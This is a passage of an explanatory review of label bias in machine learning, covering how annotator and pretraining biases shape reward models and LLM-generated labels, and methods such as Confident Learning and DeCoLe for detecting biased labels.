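A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first learns to predict the next word in a huge quantity of text. This stage, called pretraining, needs no annotators. Developers then pay annotators to compare the model's answers, and train the model to give the kind of answer the annotators prefer. The annotators' biases can therefore affect what a chatbot tells all its users. Developers and researchers also increasingly use language models in place of annotators, and the models' biases then end up in the labels.

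### Learning from preferences

An annotator sees a question with two answers and picks the better one. The developer collects thousands of these choices and fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score, r. Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2:

P(answer 1 preferred) = exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2))

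The predicted probability that an annotator prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The developer adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the annotators' choices as closely as possible, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly.

Each answer gets one score, so the formula cannot represent two groups with opposite preferences. Suppose group A supplies 80% of the annotators and prefers answer 1 in 90% of comparisons, while group B supplies the other 20% and prefers it in 10%. Answer 1 wins 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of the time. The best fit puts it 1.05 points ahead of answer 2, the same lead it would have if every annotator preferred it 74% of the time. A reward model fitted to group B alone would put it 2.2 points behind.

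The last step can make this worse. In theory, training multiplies the model's original probability of giving an answer by exp(β × r), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Here β sets how strongly training favours answers with higher reward. If the model originally gave each answer half the time, it will give answer 1 74% of the time when β is 1 and 96% of the time when β is 3. When β is 3, members of group B will therefore rarely see the answer they prefer.

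Hiring more annotators in the same proportions would change nothing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that lasting stress among annotators could shift the scores in the same way. No data support this yet, and most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, which is a different job from comparing answers.

### Whose opinions do reward models favour?

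Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, put 493 questions from US opinion surveys to seven openly available reward models and treated the scores each model gave the possible answers as its opinions. Of 60 demographic groups surveyed, the models' opinions were closest to those of people from the American South with less formal education. When the groups were ranked by how close their answers were to each model's opinions, the order was fairly similar across the seven models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups but only 0.3 for ethnic groups, so this is weak evidence of a shared racial bias.

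It also doesn't show that the annotators were Southerners. If a reward model scores all the options about the same, the result is an even spread of answers, which will resemble the answers of any group whose members are divided. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) warns of this problem in a similar measure. People with extreme political views ranked low in Elle's comparison, perhaps because they agree with each other more.

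Some of the reward models also gave higher scores to stereotyped answers, for example about whether a Muslim or a Christian planted a bomb, though the stereotypes varied between models. Elle found no evidence that instructions in the prompt could steer the models away from their biases.

### Values inherited from pretraining

A reward model's biases may come from the language model it is built on rather than from annotators. Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model further on preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma and found that their scores varied with the starting model. When a prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while a Llama-based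 model from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, favoured "Freedom". Across 27 prompts of this kind, Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and Gemma-based models to words about relationships. The pattern was reversed across another 27 prompts that asked for something bad, such as the worst thing ever. The underlying language models differed in the same way before any preference training.

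The researchers then trained their own reward models on identical preferences. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. About 100,000 comparisons or more offset most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, but both still differed from a third family, Qwen.

A reward model's preference for freedom over love isn't discrimination. But a developer who finds that a reward model treats groups unfairly can't assume that the annotators caused the problem, and replacing them may not fix it.

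### Small preferences that grow

Reward models can also exaggerate slight tendencies in annotators' choices. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to be longer, vaguer, more flattering, heavier in jargon or formatted as a list, while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, they had three people judge each of 100 pairs of answers. The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time on average, and more than half the time for jargon and vagueness.

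The training data contained only a slight tilt towards jargon. When only one of two answers had jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Across the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. Annotators had chosen lists 65.5% of the time, however, and the reward models favoured them about as much as people did. Further training on examples that marked the exaggerated answers as worse cut the average conflict to 32.5%, but most of the problem remained.

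None of these features concerned social groups, but a slight preference for one group's way of writing could grow in the same way. Elle cites 2025 work by Mire and colleagues that found dialect bias in reward models.

### The same answer for a different person

To test for group bias, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described someone as Black or white, or as female or male. They kept the pairs where this difference shouldn't affect the reply, such as requests for cooking instructions. A widely used type of reward model then scored identical answers under both prompts. It gave the higher score under the white prompt in 69% of comparisons and under the male prompt in 74%. The average difference was about 0.24 points in both cases.

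This difference does no harm in the training method the researchers used, which compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so adding 0.24 to all of them leaves their order unchanged. Apart from this shift, answers scored higher under the prompt they had been written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for sex, and this smaller effect does cause harm. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.15 raises an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to 54%. The language model therefore gets slightly more reward for tailoring its answers to race or sex when neither is relevant.

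When Demir and colleagues trained a small language model on these scores, its answers became more helpful, but its yes-or-no decisions about people differed more between groups. The four countermeasures they tried slowed the growth of this gap but didn't prevent it. The experiment doesn't show whether the reward model learned its bias from annotators or from pretraining.

### Language models as annotators

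A developer can label text without human annotators by giving a language model the text and a question about it, then recording the model's reply as the label. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) uses about 4 million judgements, collected from 19 models between January and March 2026, to test whether such labels depend on who the text seems to be about or who seems to have written it.

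For the experiment on names, Törnberg wrote 211 short biographies and chose 200 first names, 40 for each of five groups (Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic and white). The models received pairs of biographies that differed only in the name, with a minority name in one and a white name of the same sex in the other. They answered 39 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person was intelligent, aggressive or worth hiring. The effect of a name is the difference in the share of "yes" answers.

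Most effects were small. Only 116 of 2,964 tests, or 4%, were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Eighteen of the 19 models called people with Black names aggressive more often, but by 1.2 percentage points on average, and the difference was significant in only one model. The largest penalty was for self-discipline, where Black names lowered the share of "yes" answers by 6 points. Asian names raised ratings of intelligence by 4.3 points and lowered ratings of confidence by 3.6.

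So many models leaning the same way is better evidence than any single test. However, the 18 results aren't independent, because the models all judged the same biographies and names and probably learned from much of the same text. Törnberg also picked the most distinctive names for each group, so ordinary names may have smaller effects.

The experiment on dialect used 35 short texts, each in standard American English and in African American English with the same content. Here the effects were far larger:

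| Question about the text or its author | Change in "yes" answers when the text is in the dialect | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone? | −77.4 points | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker? | −68.8 points | 19 of 19 |
| Worth hiring? | −30.5 points | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent? | −17.9 points | 16 of 19 |
| Angry? | +15.3 points | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic? | +9.1 points | 18 of 19 |

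The first row is the weakest evidence of error, because whether a tone is professional is partly a matter of convention, and many people would give the same answer. Toxicity is a clearer case. If toxicity depends only on what a message means, both versions should get the same label. The 9-point gap then shows that the models' error rates differ between dialects, even if nobody knows which messages are toxic, and this difference is label bias as defined in terms of f and e.

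Törnberg made the dialect versions by applying features from a linguistic inventory, so they may contain more dialect features than people normally use. The experiment also didn't compare the model with human annotators. Human annotators too label harmless tweets in this dialect offensive more often, so the results don't show whether replacing them with a model increases or reduces the bias.

In hiring, all 19 models rated people with Black names as more worth hiring than people with white names, by 3.1 points on average, and people with Arab names by 7.6 points. But they marked down applicants who wrote in African American English by 30.5 points. Törnberg suggests that developers trained their models not to penalise minority names, because anyone can check for that, and overcorrected, but did not correct the reaction to dialect. This explanation fits the results well, but the experiment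 can't confirm it. An auditor who only swapped names on CVs would conclude that these models favour Black applicants.

### Later tests

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models whether to invite applicants for a phone interview. Some were newer than Törnberg's models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no significant difference.

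This supports Törnberg's finding on names. The overshoot may be fading, since GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. But that is one small model, and the claim that the bias has reversed since 2023 also rests on a single model from that year.

The format of an audit can affect its results as much as the names it tests. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran preregistered their analysis and compared applications for jobs, loans and medical triage that differed only by name. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. Switching between rating applicants and ranking them had about as large an effect as changing the names.

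The rating format also affects dialect bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had models rate 2,019 tweets in African American English, along with versions in standard English, on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the African American English tweets more negatively when they saw one tweet at a time, and the gap grew when they saw both versions together. Telling the models which dialect they were reading widened the gap further.

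That is worrying for preference data, because some developers now train reward models using a language model's choices between answers compared side by side. But Kondapally and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, none of them newer than the newest models Törnberg tested, so their results can't show whether the dialect penalty has shrunk as the name penalty has.

### Asking a model to answer as someone else

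If a model's default labels favour one group's view, a developer might tell it to answer as, say, a Black woman. Researchers call this demographic prompting, and they disagree about what counts as success. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, changed only the annotator's identity in the prompt and counted any resulting change in the label as bias. By this test, many of the 17 older models they studied were biased, and larger models weren't reliably better. The test suits questions with one right answer, but if women and men judge a comment differently, a model that imitates them faithfully should change its label.

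Occhipinti and colleagues gave 23 open models tweets, Reddit comments and emails that people had rated for intimacy, offensiveness or politeness on five-point scales, then compared the models' answers with those ratings. Without a demographic prompt, the models were generally closest to the ratings of white and college-educated annotators. A developer who uses a model as a neutral annotator therefore adopts some groups' views more than others'.

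Demographic prompting made this worse for models trained to follow instructions, which are the ones most people use. When the researchers told these models to rate offensiveness as a Black annotator would, the models' answers moved about 0.3 steps further from those of real Black annotators. Black annotators rated the comments as more offensive than average by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the prompt raised the models' ratings by 0.08. Women's ratings were almost the same as the average, but telling the models to answer as a woman raised their ratings by 0.04. The models' ratings seem to reflect a stereotype that women and Black people take offence more easily.

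Without instruction training, the same models did better with a demographic prompt for every racial and gender group. The problem therefore probably arises in later training, and the models may still contain useful information about how groups differ.

### Estimating a group's average view

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the best case for using models in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They asked models and people to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each of 120 comments toxic. They took the correct answers from opinions already given by at least 50 members of each group. A single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than one person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group. People outside a group were less accurate than its members, particularly when women predicted men's answers. The model was about equally accurate for women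 and men.

The model's estimate was also about as accurate as an average of three to five group members' own opinions, which is a weak standard because so few opinions give a poor estimate. Suppose 40% of women find a comment toxic. Each woman's answer counts as either 0% or 100%, so even an average of four women's answers will typically miss the true percentage by about 24 points. A model can miss by that much and still be as accurate as they are. A developer can reduce the error from asking too few women by asking more of them, but asking the model again mostly repeats its mistake.

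The finding is compatible with the failure of demographic prompting because the tasks differ. A model can estimate a percentage without playing a role, and it can do well by judging how toxic people in general find a comment, without knowing how women and men differ. Amin and colleagues measured sensitivity to differences between groups separately and found that people kept an advantage over models in some conditions. They still recommend human annotators for small or very specific groups, and for decisions where the people affected should have a say.

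### Correcting model labels with a human sample

A developer can combine cheap model labels with a few human ones. The best-known method, prediction-powered inference, has the model label every text and people label a random sample. It then adds the average difference between the two in the sample:

corrected average = model's average over all texts + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

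Suppose a model labels 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them in a minority dialect. It flags 50% of the dialect posts and 20% of the others, or 23% overall. People check a sample and find that the model's rate is 25 percentage points too high for the dialect posts and 2 points too high for the others. Subtracting the average correction of 4.3 points gives the right overall rate, 18.7%. But subtracting it from the rate for dialect posts gives 45.7%, when the true rate is 25%. Each group needs its own correction, and a random sample of 200 posts would contain only about 20 in the dialect.

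*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) extends the method to estimate how each group of annotators would rate a set of texts. After a first round of answers collected at random, a program predicts which groups the model misjudges most and collects more answers from them. It then gives those extra answers less weight so that they don't distort the result.

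The test used GPT-5.2 and POPQUORN's ratings of offensiveness, and covered three age groups. Each estimate had a range that should contain the group's true average at least 90% of the time. With the model alone, the range did so 12% of the time, or 53% when the prompt included some labelled examples and 13% when it told the model to adopt a demographic profile. With human corrections, the figure rose to 95%, and the average error fell from 14.2 percentage points for the best version of the model alone to 3.9 with a random human sample.

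Most of the benefit came from having a human sample at all, and choosing whom to ask added much less. For annotators aged 50 and over, the group the model judged least accurately, choosing whom to ask reduced the error to 5.2 points, from 5.6 with random sampling, but the average error across the three age groups rose from 3.9 to 6.0. On politeness, it helped the oldest group more, cutting their error from 13.6 points to 11.2.

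These methods correct averages but leave the individual model labels unchanged, so they are more useful to a researcher estimating what share of posts is offensive than to a developer who needs correct labels for training. They also rely on the human answers being correct. If the human labellers flag too many harmless posts in a dialect, the corrected figure will contain their error.

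## How can biased labels be found?

Developers can look for biased labels by comparing them with trusted ones. Some methods need trusted labels for a large sample of the data, and others need only a few. Developers can also look for biased labels without any trusted ones, by checking for patterns that biased labels tend to produce.

### Checking labels against a better source

The most direct check is to take a random sample from each group, get a gold label for every example, and calculate the flip rates f and e. *Using Machine Bias to Measure Human Bias* (Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2024) suggests that gold labels could come from professional fact-checkers reviewing articles that online workers have rated, or from senior recruiters with plenty of time reassessing candidates whom a colleague judged in a hurry.

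The rechecked sample has to include both posts labelled hateful and posts labelled harmless. Someone who rechecks only the posts labelled hateful can't calculate the miss rate, the share of truly hateful posts that annotators labelled harmless. The sample also has to include enough hateful posts about each group. If a tenth of 1,000 randomly chosen posts concern a small group and 20 of those are truly hateful, a measured miss rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Sampling more heavily from the small group narrows this margin but costs more.

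A gold label can also be wrong. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that researchers usually score human and algorithmic decisions against the available labels, which are often imperfect proxies for what the decision-makers care about. Li and colleagues noted in 2022 that many tasks, from radiology to spotting misinformation, have no single gold standard. Checking labels against gold labels misses any bias that both sets share. For example, if the whole medical profession tends to overlook an illness in women, comparing one doctor's diagnoses with a panel's will not reveal the oversight.

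### Separating accuracy from strictness

Two groups can have the same error rate for different reasons. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separately measures how well annotators can tell two kinds of example apart and how much evidence they require before giving an answer (their threshold). *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Facebook adapted the method to compare the thresholds that labellers apply to different groups.

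The theory assumes that each post gives the annotator some amount of evidence that it breaks the rules. The amounts follow one bell curve for harmless posts and another, further to the right, for posts that do break the rules. The annotator flags everything above a threshold. If z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1), then:

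accuracy = z(1 − f) − z(e)

threshold = −½ × [z(1 − f) + z(e)]

Here 1 − f is the share of rule-breaking posts that annotators flag, and e is the share of harmless posts they flag. A threshold of 0 lies halfway between the two curves, and a negative threshold means annotators flag posts on less evidence.

| Posts about | Rule-breaking posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Accuracy | Threshold |
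|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Group B | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Group C | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |

Annotators wrongly flag 31% of harmless posts about B and the same share of those about C. They can tell which posts break the rules as well for B as for A, but they judge posts about B more strictly, so clearer rules might help. They judge posts about C no more strictly than posts about A but often can't tell which ones break the rules, perhaps because they don't know the slang, so they need more context.

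A lower threshold isn't proof of prejudice, because annotators who want to make as few mistakes as possible should demand less evidence where violations are more common. In this example, the best threshold would be −0.5 for group B if 73% of the posts about it broke the rules, and 0 for group A if half did. People who write harmless posts about group B would still have more of them removed than people who write harmless posts about group A.

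The calculation needs gold labels, and one pair of error rates isn't enough to show whether the bell curves are a good description. The calculation also doesn't test whether the rule itself is fair. A rule that banned one group's slang would pass if labellers applied it accurately. Bakalar and colleagues deliberately treat the fairness of a policy as separate from whether labellers apply it evenly, and they exclude the choice of label from what they call label bias.

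### Measuring a decision-maker's bias with few gold labels

Often the gold labels are few and cover different cases from the ones a decision-maker handled. A hospital might have an expert panel's verdict on 200 patients, none of whom saw the doctor it wants to assess. Dong and colleagues get around this by using a model's tendency to copy the bias in its labels:

1. Train a model on the decision-maker's past decisions.
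2. Adjust it so that it is fair when scored against those same decisions. This is meant to remove bias that comes from training and leave only what the model copied.
3. Run the model on the cases with gold labels and compare its errors between groups.

Wang and colleagues' formula for hidden unfairness, given earlier, shows why this can work. Suppose the adjusted model approves 80% of the people a recruiter passed and 20% of those the recruiter failed, in both groups. On the gold cases, it approves 74% of the truly qualified people in group A and 62% in group B. Dividing the 12-point gap by 0.6, the difference between 80% and 20%, gives 20 points. The recruiter's rate of wrongly failing qualified people is therefore 20 percentage points higher in group B than in group A.

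Dong and colleagues tested their method on several kinds of data and human bias, and it performed as well as or better than the alternatives. Because the method uses gold labels, it can detect a recruiter who consistently rejects good candidates from one school, provided the gold cases include people from that school. But the arithmetic above assumes the recruiter's mistakes are random among a group's qualified members. If the model reproduces those mistakes more accurately than other decisions, the estimate will be too high. The method also rates the recruiter as a whole and can't show which labels are wrong.

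Economists can also look for bias by modelling how people reach their decisions. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) did this for staff who evaluated applicants on an online lending platform. It found both preference-based bias, a liking for one sex regardless of profit, and belief-based bias, a mistaken or exaggerated idea of how the sexes differ as borrowers. In simulations, removing either one raised the company's profits and narrowed the gap between men's and women's true positive rates. The distinction matters because better information might correct a belief but not a preference. However, separating the two depends on assumptions about how the staff weighed risk and reward, and different assumptions might fit the same decisions.

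Audit studies, in which researchers send out matched applications, can also measure bias in current decisions, but they don't identify which stored labels are wrong.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

A shared prejudice can make annotators agree on a wrong answer, just as a badly written rule can, so high agreement can mislead a developer without gold labels into thinking the labels are sound. Dong and colleagues reject the common practice of combining many people's decisions to estimate the right answer, because stereotypes may be widespread among the people being assessed. They prefer a panel that works under conditions meant to reduce bias, such as less time pressure and more discussion.

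### Confident Learning

A model can point out labels that look wrong given the rest of the data. The best-known method of this kind is Confident Learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, released with an open-source program called cleanlab. It works with any model that outputs probabilities:

1. Split the data into parts, train a model on all but one, and predict the labels of the part left out. Repeat until every example has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
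2. For each possible label, average the predicted probability of that label over the examples that carry it. This average is the label's threshold.
3. Flag an example if the predicted probability of a different label reaches that label's threshold. If several do, choose the most probable.
4. Count the flagged examples for each pair of labels, and use the counts to estimate how often one label turns into another.
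5. Remove the suspicious examples and train a new model on the rest.

Using an average as the threshold corrects for a model that assigns probabilities that are too high for one label and too low for another. A fixed cut-off of 50% would rarely flag an example as one that should have the second label. On ImageNet, the method estimated that 645 photos of missiles carried the broader label "projectile".

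Confident Learning is one of the tools mentioned earlier that assume the chance of an error depends only on the true label. A leopard is more likely to be labelled "jaguar" than "bathtub", but the chance of each mistake is the same for every leopard. Applied to people, this means that f and e are the same in every group.

A made-up example shows how the method can fail when that is untrue. Group A has 400 job applicants and group B has 200, and half of each group is qualified. Staff wrongly failed 5% of the qualified people in A and 40% of those in B, and wrongly passed 10% of the unqualified people in each group. Suppose the features show whether each applicant is qualified and which group they belong to, and the model estimates each applicant's chance of being passed exactly.

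| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people wrongly failed | 10 | 40 |
| Predicted chance of a pass for a qualified person | 95% | 60% |
| Threshold for "pass", all applicants together | 78% | 78% |
| Wrongly failed people flagged | 10 of 10 | 0 of 40 |
| Threshold for "pass", each group separately | 87% | 53% |
| Wrongly failed people flagged | 10 of 10 | 40 of 40 |

With one threshold for everyone, the method corrects every such error in the group that staff treated well and none in the other group. The model gives qualified people in B a chance below 78% because staff so often failed people like them. Removing the flagged labels would therefore make the data more biased. If the model could not infer group membership from the features, it would give all qualified people the same 83% chance, and the method would flag all 50 mistakes.

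### Running the procedure within each group

The last two rows of the table follow Decoupled Confident Learning (DeCoLe), which *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* (2023) introduced and Li and colleagues tested more widely in 2025. DeCoLe trains a separate model for each group and calculates two thresholds from that model's predictions: the average for people with a positive label and the average for people with a negative one. It flags a negative label if the prediction for that person is at or above the first threshold, and a positive label if the prediction is at or below the second. Li and colleagues proved that DeCoLe flags every wrong label and no correct ones when f and e are below 50% in every group and the models' predictions are ideal, or off by only a limited random amount.

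Li and colleagues first tested DeCoLe on 10,000 artificial cases. In one version, 30% of the positive cases in the smaller group were labelled negative, 10% of the negative cases in the larger group were labelled positive, and other errors were rarer. Co-Teaching, a rival method, trains two neural networks that pick out examples for each other that are probably labelled correctly. They counted the examples Co-Teaching discarded as suspected errors.

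| Share of wrong labels found | Smaller group | Larger group |
|---|---|---|
| DeCoLe | 70% | 73% |
| Confident Learning | 27% | 67% |
| Co-Teaching | 27% | 64% |
| Random selection | 8% | 8% |

The evaluation also measured how many of the unflagged labels were correct. Neither measure counts false alarms, so a method could improve on both by flagging more labels. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that this did not happen here, because DeCoLe and Confident Learning each flagged about 11 or 12% of the smaller group's labels. Nearly all of DeCoLe's flags were correct, compared with about two fifths of Confident Learning's.

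The artificial data also favoured DeCoLe because every method used straight-line models, and the features predicted the true label so differently in the two groups that no single straight-line model could fit both. DeCoLe also outperformed the other methods when Li and colleagues gave both groups the same error rates, so part of its advantage came from fitting a separate model to each group and was unrelated to biased labels.

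The test on real data used posts from a hate speech dataset published by Kennedy and colleagues in 2020, which has two labels for each post. The ordinary label comes from asking people directly whether a post is hate speech. The gold label combines answers about eight aspects of the post, such as whether it humiliates someone or incites violence, and excludes inconsistent raters. *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning* had used the same dataset to study posts about young adults and seniors. The 2025 test covered nine target groups, four defined by sexuality, three by race and two by gender, each with at least 3,000 posts.

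For all nine groups, DeCoLe found a larger share of the hateful posts wrongly labelled harmless than Confident Learning, Co-Teaching or random selection. For wrong labels overall, it ranked first for eight groups and second for posts about men. This is better evidence than the artificial test, because real errors don't fit the method's assumptions neatly. But the test used only one dataset, and the gold labels also came from people rating posts. If the raters shared a prejudice, it could have affected both the original and the gold labels without the test detecting it.

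DeCoLe also requires a record of each person's group and enough examples from each group to train a model. It therefore can't be used for many small groups, or for datasets that don't record race or sex.

### A bias that follows the features

Confident Learning and DeCoLe flag labels that a model predicts are improbable, so they miss any prejudice consistent enough for the model to predict. In the hiring example, staff wrongly failed 40 qualified people from group B. If those 40 are scattered at random among the group's qualified members, DeCoLe finds them all. But if staff failed them because they went to a particular school, the model learns that qualified applicants from that school fail. It then gives them a near-zero chance of passing, so their labels aren't flagged. DeCoLe assumes that errors depend only on group and true label, which excludes this case, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

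The methods can even flag correct labels as mistakes. If a fairer assessor had passed two of the 40, the model would estimate that each had about a 5% chance of a pass, and both methods would flag those two labels. A developer who deleted everything flagged would remove the only evidence that people from the school could be qualified.

For the same reason, a search for surprising costs would not have exposed the bias in the cost-based health algorithm, which predicted costs well.

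Flagged labels also need a human check when no group of people is involved. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the label errors that Confident Learning flagged in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos, with the answers of many human viewers. The flagged errors did not match the ones that people recognised.

### Comparing how well a model ranks each group

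A different approach looks for signs of label bias in the dataset as a whole. Ceccon and colleagues train a model on the recorded labels and measure how well it ranks people. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person with a positive label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person with a negative one. Their Separation Difference is the average of two comparisons:

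- the AUC within the advantaged group, minus the AUC within the disadvantaged group
- the chance that an advantaged positive outranks a disadvantaged negative, minus the chance that a disadvantaged positive outranks an advantaged negative

If the first comparison gives a difference of 0.10 (0.90 − 0.80) and the second gives 0.20 (0.94 − 0.74), the Separation Difference is 0.15. The measure is based on the idea that wrong labels make a group harder to rank. To test this, the researchers changed up to 95% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative. The Separation Difference rose on nearly all their datasets but barely changed on the COMPAS data.

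The measure's definition suggests a possible reason. When some qualified people in the disadvantaged group are labelled negative, the model ranks that group less well, which raises the first comparison. But those people also have high scores, so advantaged positives outrank the group's recorded negatives less often, which lowers the second. If the scores carry no information about group membership, the two effects cancel exactly. The measure therefore rises mainly when the model can tell the groups apart and gives the disadvantaged group lower scores. The features in the COMPAS data reveal race only weakly. This can't be the full explanation, though, because the measure did rise on Folktables, a US census dataset whose features reveal race about as weakly.

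The Separation Difference can also be high when the labels are correct. Suppose people with positive labels score 1.5 standard deviations above the others in both groups, but everyone in the disadvantaged group scores half a standard deviation lower because fewer of its members really are qualified. The Separation Difference is then about 0.08, even though every label is correct. Features that are less informative about one group would also raise it. A bias that follows the features can leave it unchanged or even lower it, because a model can easily rank people whom staff rejected by a simple rule.

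Ceccon and colleagues' Data Bias Profile combines the Separation Difference with the gap in size between the groups and a measure of how well the features predict the protected attribute. Anyone with the dataset can calculate it without outside data. Ceccon and colleagues set no level at which a value becomes worrying, and they warn that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that differ.

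In the Adult dataset, their main example, 45% of married people and 7% of everyone else had a recorded income above $50,000. A real gap that large could produce the profile comparing these groups, which they read as a sign of considerable label bias. Checking the recorded incomes against tax records for the same people would show whether the labels were wrong.

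## Does it help to collect more data, drop features or predict something else?

A developer who suspects that the labels are biased could collect more data, remove some features or train the model to predict something else. Collecting more data, the usual advice when a model serves one group badly, addresses a shortage of examples rather than bias in the labels.

### Missing people and wrong labels

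Ceccon and colleagues compared the two problems directly. They ran eight tests on seven datasets, using two different protected attributes for one dataset. In each test they set aside some of the data for testing and damaged the rest, either by removing members of the disadvantaged group or by flipping some of its favourable labels to unfavourable. They trained each model ten times and measured the equal opportunity gap, which is the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's.

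| Dataset (disadvantaged group) | Gap with the original data | 80% of the group removed | 20% of its favourable labels flipped | All of them flipped | How well the features reveal the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult incomes (women) | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 93% |
| Adult incomes (unmarried people) | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 99% |
| COMPAS (Black defendants) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 69% |
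| Crime rates (communities classed as not white) | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 98% |
| Folktables employment (people who are not white) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 68% |
| German credit (people aged 25 or under) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 79% |
| Chest X-rays (women) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 99.8% |
| Skin photos (people with dark skin) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 89% |

On the Adult dataset, removing 80% of the women from the training data barely changed the gap. Flipping 20% of women's favourable labels raised it from 8 percentage points to 21, the same gap that resulted from removing every woman. In the other seven tests, removing the whole group significantly widened the gap only for chest X-rays, and only from 0.01 to 0.06.

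This is probably because a model can use data about one group to make predictions about another. If graduates in management jobs tend to earn more than $50,000 whatever their sex, a model can learn this from men and apply it to women. Flipped labels teach the model that a woman with the same job and degree is less likely to earn that much.

Ceccon and colleagues also combined the two kinds of damage. When they flipped 20% of the favourable labels, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data gave a smaller gap than keeping it in six of the eight tests. They conclude that adding a group with carelessly chosen labels may do its members more harm than good. The evidence is thin, because the difference was larger than its standard deviation in only one of those six tests, the one on unmarried people in the Adult data. In that test, leaving the group out had already helped a little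 before any labels were flipped.

The researchers use "unbiased" to mean only that their test sets are random samples of the original data. The COMPAS test labels still record arrests, and the Adult labels still record incomes. If the original record already missed 10% of a group's qualified members, flipping 20% of the remaining favourable labels would raise the true flip rate f from 10% to 28%. The experiment would measure the effect of that increase but not the harm from the first 10%. The researchers also flipped labels at random, whereas real prejudice may follow a pattern.

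Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They suggest that developers with a small amount of carefully labelled data from a disadvantaged group use it for testing, where it can reveal a problem, before using it for training.

### Why proxy features make it worse

Flipped labels can teach a model to treat one group less favourably only if the features show who belongs to it. In the COMPAS and Folktables data, where the features only weakly reveal race, the gap didn't change significantly even when all the group's favourable labels were flipped. In the four tests where the features revealed the group best, the gap rose to between 0.48 and 0.67.

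Flipped labels can do harm even when the gap between groups is small. When a model can't tell the groups apart, the flipped labels lower its predictions for both. If two groups of equal size have the same features and all the favourable labels in one are flipped, the recorded success rate for any given set of features falls by half, and qualified people in both groups are more likely to be rejected. Ceccon and colleagues saw the advantaged group's true positive rate fall in this way on the COMPAS, Folktables and German credit data.

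Eight tests on such different datasets can't establish that proxy features were the cause, so the researchers also varied the features within a dataset. They repeatedly removed the feature most closely correlated with the protected attribute and retrained the model. As the remaining features revealed less about the group, flipping labels had less effect on the gap. This is better evidence, but removing features also makes a model's predictions worse, and a model that approves almost no one will also have a small gap.

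### Buying more labels from the same source

More labels can make a model less fair even while its test results improve. Li and colleagues showed this in 2022 with active learning, in which a program chooses the examples for annotators to label next. They compared five ways of choosing, three of them designed to improve fairness. One of those three, adaptive sampling, checks which group the model predicts less accurately and favours that group when it picks the next example.

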